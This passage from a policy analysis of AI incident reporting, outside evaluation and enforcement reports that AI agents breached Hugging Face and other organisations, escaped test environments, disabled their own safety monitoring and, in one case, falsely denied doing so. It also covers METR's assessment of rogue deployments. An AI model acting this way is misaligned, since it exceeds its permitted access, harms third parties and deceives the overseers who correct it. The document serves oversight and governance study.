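Arnold and Llerena consider the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential for harm, and this breach fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level of ability that "could allow for real loss of control".

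Whether the breach showed an "increased" risk depends on the baseline, which the statute does not specify. The breach revealed a much larger risk than OpenAI believed there was in June, but the change in the likelihood of a mass-casualty event may have been small. A company therefore has room to choose the comparison that lets it avoid reporting.

California's officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before the August reports came out. A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

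That is true of the law, but it doesn't answer the criticism. An unreleased model attacking another company without any person telling it to reveals much more about catastrophic risk than criminals stealing an AI company's customer list. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, complained at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public may not learn much more from the agency's first annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, due on 1 January 2027, because the summary will be anonymised and need not include events below the threshold.

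A legal duty to report would not have made OpenAI disclose the incident sooner. If OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, California's deadline would have been 4 August, and a 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July. OpenAI published its account on 21 July, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was also in contact with law enforcement. The account gave much more detail than California's form requires. A legal duty would matter more for a company that preferred not to disclose an incident.

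### Other incidents come to light

On 20 July, OpenAI announced that it had paused another unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. On 28 July, the company updated its statement on the Hugging Face breach to say that the agents responsible had also used four accounts on four other services, and that models in other tests had accessed a few more. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations.

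Some of these events became known only because someone other than the developer found them. On 3 August, the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a test that began on 25 July. The institute had identified 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

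By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June, months before the public learned of them. In one case in June, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's November article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

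The state laws would probably not have helped Australia even if the Medicare breach had met their definition. They require a developer to report to state agencies, but not to notify the organisation its model attacked. Data-breach laws like California's require the hacked organisation to report the breach, which it can't do if it hasn't detected it. A developer that discovers an intrusion by its own agent may be the only party that knows about it.

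On 20 October, OpenAI described two more recent cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The agents interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested the agents might only have been too persistent, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. These cases fit the fourth category's wording on deception and monitoring better than the Hugging Face breach does, but it is again unclear whether they demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

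The published cases can't show how common such incidents are. In July, KQED pointed out that developers who had disclosed nothing might still have had similar failures. OpenAI's long list may mean that its agents misbehave more often, or that the company looked harder and published more of what it found.

### Proposals for wider reporting

Arnold and Llerena would require a report whenever an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about risk. Such events would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would count even if nobody got hurt. Under existing laws, a company doesn't have to report an event until it knows whether the event involved deception or raised catastrophic risk, but investigators often need a report to find that out.

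Arnold and Llerena would also require more detail. A useful report on the breach would have covered how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how the company detected and stopped them, and whether it had seen anything similar before. OpenAI eventually disclosed much of this voluntarily, including the damaging fact that staff had noticed warning signs in May. They want agencies to have the power to demand such information, and to refine the list of reportable events as some of them become familiar.

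OpenAI made a narrower proposal on 21 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for potentially serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules for the whole development process. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks 18 days earlier.

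The table compares how the different definitions would probably apply to some of these events and to one hypothetical theft.

| Event | Current state definition | OpenAI's definition | Arnold and Llerena's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access, May | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Hugging Face breach, July | Disputed | Covered | Covered |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's own networks, July | Disputed | Not covered | Covered |
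| Medicare portal breach, June | Probably not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Theft of model weights by a person, with no injury | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

OpenAI's definition would cover the kind of event that had just embarrassed it, but would leave out most of the warning signs. An agent that takes over its developer's own network may be more dangerous than one that reads another company's files, since it could interfere with training or monitoring there. The definition would be better if it also covered attacks on the developer. Even so, in making the request, OpenAI acknowledged the important point that a model can be dangerous before release. Calvin welcomed this, though he criticised other parts of OpenAI's statement.

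### The costs of a low threshold

An agency that receives too many reports can't read them properly. If Anthropic had separately reported each of the 141,006 times its models had unintended internet access in one evaluation, an official spending ten minutes on each report would have needed 23,501 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work, to read them all. Only the three incidents in which the models hacked real websites deserved an official's attention. A sensible rule would require individual reports on such break-ins and a single periodic count of the rest. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports.

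Fast deadlines also burden the people who understand an incident best, who are usually busy stopping it. Early accounts are often wrong. In July, OpenAI wrote that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, but METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked. Arnold and Llerena propose a brief notice where a full report would interfere with the response, followed by a thorough account once the company has resolved the incident. The EU's schedule of updates already works roughly this way. Arnold and Llerena would allow more time for many incidents that don't need an emergency response.

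A broad duty to report incidents, like a duty to disclose weak internal procedures, could discourage companies from looking for problems. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power face the same difficulty when they collect reports of near misses. Confidential reporting reduces it, but the rules also need to require a minimum level of monitoring of AI agents, or developers can avoid reporting incidents by not checking for them. OpenAI's proposal is stronger than most on this point because it would make monitoring compulsory.

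However, monitoring is expensive, and large companies can afford it more easily. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that the proposed rules could create a "moat" protecting established developers from newer ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself had argued a year earlier that start-ups often couldn't absorb compliance costs. The objection applies most strongly to continuous monitoring and new security systems, and much less to a short notice that an agent has broken into somebody else's computers, which even a small developer could write in an hour.

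## Outside review of developers' reports

METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach after agents had attacked another company. Outsiders can also examine a developer's risk assessment before anything goes wrong. They may read a finished report, assess the company using its internal models and data, or work inside the company for weeks or months. METR has done all three, and the terms differed considerably.

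| | Reading a finished report | Assessing a company with access to its models and data | Working inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Pilot with four developers, February to March 2026 | METR's work at Anthropic, from August 2026 |
| What the reviewer sees | The internal version of the report | The strongest internal models, and private information about their use and monitoring | Internal data and staff; since October, most of the tools that Anthropic's own risk team uses |
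| Who selects the reviewer | The company | METR and each company, by agreement | The company |
| Who pays | Donors to METR | Donors to METR | Donors to METR |
| Who may redact | The company, any part | Each company, private information about itself | The company, any private information |
| Who may stop publication | The company | Nobody, but a company could withdraw silently first | Nobody, under the October terms |

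METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). It does accept free tokens, which are credits for running the companies' models, and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering.

### Reading a finished report

Outside reviewers can check whether the evidence in a finished report supports its conclusion and whether the public version leaves out anything important. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report mostly represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

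METR's review two months later was harsher. Anthropic's February Risk Report had rated the risk from automated research as very low, partly because of a staff survey. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

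METR accepted the rating anyway, because its own tests supported it and there were no public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. That is a reasonable way to judge a model that many people have used for months, but it would not work for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the public has never used. A reviewer of such a model would depend much more on what the company chose to write down.

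METR's next review of this kind, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October and concerned the August report. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Even an unused veto affects what readers can infer, because if Anthropic had blocked an unfavourable review, the public would probably not have known it existed.

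### The four-company pilot

In a progress report, METR (2025) set out a plan to assess each developer as a whole, at regular intervals, and combine the results into a public judgement about the industry. It tested the plan with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes as it works. The companies also answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

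METR based its conclusion about rogue deployments on whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. It found that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. Because the pilot was not tied to a product launch, it could cover models that a review at release would have missed. METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026.

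No company could veto the public report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. Each company could still leave without explanation until it approved the use of its private information. All four named companies stayed, but the rule makes the result harder to interpret because readers can't know whether a fifth left when it saw what the assessment was likely to conclude.

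Each company could also remove or anonymise private information about itself. METR mentioned these redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It wrote that needing good relationships with the companies affected the pilot's design and some smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

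METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises makes the conclusions easier to trust. The most serious compromise was probably the decision not to compare developers. A regulator with limited staff needs to know which developer has the weakest monitoring, and METR was the only outsider able to identify it.

### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

On 5 November, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August Risk Report. The same day, it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

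METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but gave more access than METR had expected.

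Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

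METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the company's progress is now 2.0 times the old rate, and AI supplied 80% of the extra 1.0, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Faster coding doesn't speed up a training run that takes weeks, and many of the extra experiments it allows will produce nothing useful.

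### Had the July models crossed the threshold?

Anthropic's August report put the company below its early warning threshold for automated research, which is roughly a doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

These two judgements are compatible, since an early warning should come before the danger. The doubt is whether Anthropic recognised the warning. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show which side of 2 the true figure is on, so the answer depends on the company's own judgement. METR's October estimate doesn't settle the matter either, because it describes a later period. Brinsa also notes that Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which may make the increase look larger than it was.

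METR found a difference between the public and private versions that readers of the public report could not have seen. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

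The public sentence may have been a fair summary of Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the doubt where doubt mattered. The policy's redaction rules don't prevent this, because a company can redact nothing and still word a claim more confidently than it did in its private analysis. An outsider who can compare the two versions is a good safeguard.

### Evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic let METR freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It told METR it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

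This arrangement lets readers see where the redactions are, but they still have to rely on METR's account of what was removed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Britain's House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for the full text on 27 November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She conceded that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that even good reasons against publishing the text did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it privately.

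Byrne is right about the principle. Anthropic had already shown the evidence to one outside body under an agreement, so it evidently believes that some outsiders can keep a secret. The company could reasonably worry that politicians and their staff are more likely to leak and lack the expertise to interpret training data. If so, it could give a second technical group the same evidence and let that group publish whether it agrees with METR.

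METR itself prefers more openness. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her personal views, argues for "evidence transparency", meaning that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that work, independent scientists could join the debate over standards, and outsiders could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face breach came fairly close to this ideal, and that a careful reader's interpretation of it would be "about as good as mine". Readers are much less able to judge the November assessment for themselves.

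### From inviting reviewers to embedding them

Anthropic did most of this voluntarily, because its policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Otherwise, the company decides whether to invite a reviewer, whom to invite and what to show them.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it was following its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the Accord's signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

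A pledge to "partner" could mean anything from sharing a document with outside reviewers to giving them access to the company's offices and systems. The partner could be an auditor, who checks whether the company followed its own procedures, or an evaluator, who tests whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have since carried out their pledges in different ways.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access. It gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and permissions close to those of its own risk assessment team, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. It wants its evaluators to be experts who hold no shares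 in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail. Each has a defined task:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending a team of six for four months to test whether models could work against OpenAI covertly.
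- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring again.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce is the fourth assessor.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction on publishing what employees say protects against misunderstandings, but it could also keep out the most useful information insiders can offer, their accounts of things the company never wrote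 down.

Mowshowitz is pleased with the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems correct, because METR can set its own priorities only within one training run, while an evaluator with an employee's access could follow a lead into another run or another team's systems. The first warning signs of the Hugging Face breach came from a training run and the attack came from a later test, so an assessor confined to either would have missed the other.

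### What embedded evaluators should do

Until recently, outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this kind of testing could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which began much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its internal agents or how staff respond to an alarm.

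GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and others, recommends that embedded evaluators start with how a company monitors its agents, what permissions and security controls apply to them, and how well the models are aligned. It also recommends that the assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Outside reports would then come out at least as often as Anthropic's own, which appear every three to six months.

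Evaluators disagree about how to use this access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test a developer's safety claims. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will test the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Cotra objects that most of what companies say about losing control of AI is too vague to verify, and that no company makes claims covering all the important questions. She wants evaluators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and looking for evidence.

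Apollo's method suits narrow claims like the one about internal use, and its results are easier to compare from one quarter to the next. It works badly for broad conclusions such as "the risk is low". It can also miss dangers that a company wouldn't think to make a claim about, such as agents leaving each other notes on an internal service. An embedded team should probably spend part of its time checking a fixed set of claims and the rest investigating anything strange it notices.

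Giving outside evaluators deep access creates a security risk. In an August update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and calls both incidents near-misses. An evaluator that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target, and a small non-profit can't easily match those developers' defences. Embedding evaluators within a company may reduce this risk, because they can work on its computers and leave the data there.

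### Is METR a meaningful check on Anthropic?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR could not play that role because it is too small and too close to Anthropic, and it has no authority.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. The free tokens METR receives are worth money, and part of its funding is connected to Anthropic's investors. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, backed the organisation from which METR split off. METR later received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had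 funded. Gyges suspects the money was always likely to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

METR's published work is the best evidence against the charge of bias. METR wrote in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November that the company might have missed its own warning threshold. The headline estimate of a twofold acceleration is weaker evidence of independence, because Chan and Huamani reported that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may well like to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast.

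Bias could also affect what METR leaves out, which readers can't examine. METR acknowledges in its account of the pilot that its relationships with companies influenced some of its choices about what to omit. These ties are a good reason to want a second evaluator without them, though they don't show that METR's conclusions are wrong. Gyges's suggestion that an accounting firm publicly review METR for conflicts of interest is also sensible, and the review would cost little compared with the trust at stake.

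METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, were enough to answer one question about the pace of research, with wide uncertainty. That would not be enough to verify every safety commitment of a company whose agents act around the clock. Even with the team of six that arrived in October, Gyges's objection still applies to the broad role that Amodei described. More evaluators would help, as would promising less about what they can check.

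Gyges is clearly right about authority. A bank can't dismiss its regulator, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and METR can't order the company to change anything. As a commenter on METR's summary of the pilot wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." A month after Gyges wrote, the October terms addressed part of the problem by removing the veto over publication, but they did not give METR a right to continued access.

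Cotra's position partly answers this, since evaluators can produce useful evidence without having power over anyone. She thinks nobody yet knows enough to write the standards that a regulator would enforce, and that investigations are how people will learn. This is a good defence of METR's work, but not of Amodei's comparison with banking. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's will require developers to admit an auditor, starting in 2028, and mainly to check compliance. Until then, a company could make its evaluators harder to dismiss by promising to announce publicly whenever it ends or narrows their access, and to let them publish their own account of why.

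### Internal audit

Internal auditors, who are standard in listed companies, finance and the public sector, examine whether an organisation's controls work. They report to its board so that the managers they are checking can't hide the results. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that such checks yet covered all of a frontier developer's governance, or its compliance with its own safety framework.

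The paper distinguishes audits of models, systems and governance. An audit of a model examines whether its dangerous-capability tests reflect its actual behavior. This is the most direct check, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release, and goes out of date quickly. An audit of systems covers access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills for this, and the controls change more slowly than the models. An audit of governance checks who can approve a risky decision and whether warnings reach them.

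Audits of systems and governance seem the most valuable for internal use, because outside evaluators already do some of the model testing. Before the Hugging Face breach, an auditor at OpenAI could have traced a few earlier warnings to see who received them and what those people did, and might have found that such warnings weren't reaching the leaders who needed them. At Anthropic, an auditor could check whether the monitors cover the share of agent activity stated in the Risk Report.

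Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive who works for the company and brings in outside specialists. The executive can decide how much secret material each specialist needs to see. A fully in-house team would be safer for secrets but less independent, and a fully outsourced one would have the opposite problem. They also recommend auditing different subjects at different intervals. Major models come out about every 110 days, so roughly three would be released between yearly audits of models, but yearly audits of the board's procedures may be enough.

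The EU's Code of Practice gives companies some reason to set up an internal audit team. It requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking that they manage systemic risk properly, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The Code doesn't specify who should do the checking, so using an internal audit team would be one way to comply.

Internal audit can't replace outside review, because the company still pays the auditors and the public doesn't see their findings. A board can read a critical audit and launch a product anyway. Auditors are also poorly placed to settle scientific questions on which even specialists lack agreed methods, such as whether a model is hiding its abilities.

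Internal auditors have more time than outside evaluators. METR's staff could not have checked in eleven weeks whether Anthropic's logs were complete or whether the figures in its Risk Report matched the underlying records, but auditors who work there all year could. If the auditors also gave their findings to the embedded evaluators, that small outside team could spend its limited time on the company's judgements about risk.

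## Penalties, lawsuits and whistleblowers

METR can criticise a risk report, but only a government can penalise the company that wrote it. In the American states this power belongs to the attorney general, who has to go to court. The penalty clause of SB 53, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies when a large frontier developer does any of the following:

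- fails to publish or send a required document, or sends one that does not comply with the law
- makes a false or misleading statement that SB 53 prohibits
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- breaks its own safety framework

Each violation can cost up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that the failure hurt anyone or that the company intended it. A false statement case is harder to win, because the statement must be material and the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Lateness is also hard to prove for summaries of internal use, since a developer can set its own schedule.

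The clause applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the clause provides no penalty if they fail to do so.

Illinois allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York's amended RAISE Act has the same limits. The European Commission can fine a company directly under Article 101 of the AI Act, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. The last column of the table applies each limit to an imaginary company with yearly revenue of $10 billion.

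| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can act | Maximum for a first violation by the imaginary company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, in court | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general, in court | $1 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general, in court | $1 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | $300 million |

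Late amendments to California's bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties and doesn't let a court order a developer to redo a weak assessment, though that may be what the public most needs.

### How a published promise becomes binding

Before 2026, a developer that broke its safety framework risked mainly embarrassment. Under SB 53, the attorney general can now sue a company for failing to follow its framework or for misdescribing its compliance. The good-faith exception covers only misdescriptions, so a company that sincerely misreads its framework could still owe a penalty for breaking it.

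The company writes the rules that the state enforces. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, said in September, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." His group has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its main set of safety rules. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over what that rating required. The framework calls for special safeguards against misalignment in models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project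 said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, the company had said that the safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged from indirect tests and the opinion of its own experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

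The Midas Project objected that OpenAI couldn't be sure the new model fell short, because the company's previous, weaker model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It also said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

The second objection is stronger. A company may interpret its own policy, but its interpretation deserves little weight if the company first offers it when releasing the model it is meant to excuse. A court might still hesitate to impose a penalty. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but a safety framework isn't a contract, and courts are reluctant to punish anyone under an unclear rule.

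### The Astra complaint, September 2026

The second complaint relies on a different document. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements. As Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports, it commits the company to assessing every new model in four categories:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
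- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

OpenAI is to assign a model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, and each tier calls for particular safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their system cards assigned no tiers and had no sections matching the four categories.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. It described the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices align with regulatory requirements. But the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework, used in place of the newer one, has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face breach had just made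 prominent.

This complaint is much easier to judge than the first, because anyone can check whether a system card lists the tiers. OpenAI's best defence may be that it assigned them but didn't publish them. That would answer the charge that it failed to assess the models, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a model.

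The possible penalty depends on how a court counts violations, because the penalty clause doesn't define the term. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations this year, which would mean up to $3 million. If a court counted each missing category in each of the three releases as a separate violation, there would be twelve, for up to $12 million.

Neither complaint has led to a publicly known penalty. In February the attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so The Midas Project cannot bring that suit.

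### Why a company might promise less

OpenAI exposed itself to the September complaint by making specific promises. If it had promised only to "consider loss of control where appropriate", the Midas Project would have had no specific commitment to check. After the two complaints, lawyers will probably advise developers to replace numbers and fixed steps with words like "may" and "where relevant". SB 53 also lets a developer amend its framework and publish the new version and its reasons up to 30 days later, so it can withdraw an inconvenient promise shortly before it would have broken it.

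A company that makes careful promises in its framework currently takes on more legal risk than one that makes loose ones. There are limits to how loose a framework can be, because it must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, and one that said almost nothing about a subject might not comply. Customers and staff also read these policies, and an obviously empty one would be embarrassing. A legal minimum for the content of assessments would reduce the disadvantage of making careful promises, because every developer would then have some specific duties that it couldn't avoid by leaving them out of its own policy.

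### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and broke its internal policies. It also alleges that the company misled customers and the public by assuring them its tests were secure and closely monitored.

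OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Many of the others may have been trivial, but a public that relies on voluntary disclosure can't tell whether they were.

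The state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

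OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and said the company would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general. The complaint disputes that OpenAI has engaged constructively, alleging that it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

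The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents against each of two defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than a single maximum penalty under SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled. At $2,500 per person, each defendant would owe up to $250 million for misleading 100,000 users.

### Where SB 53 fits in

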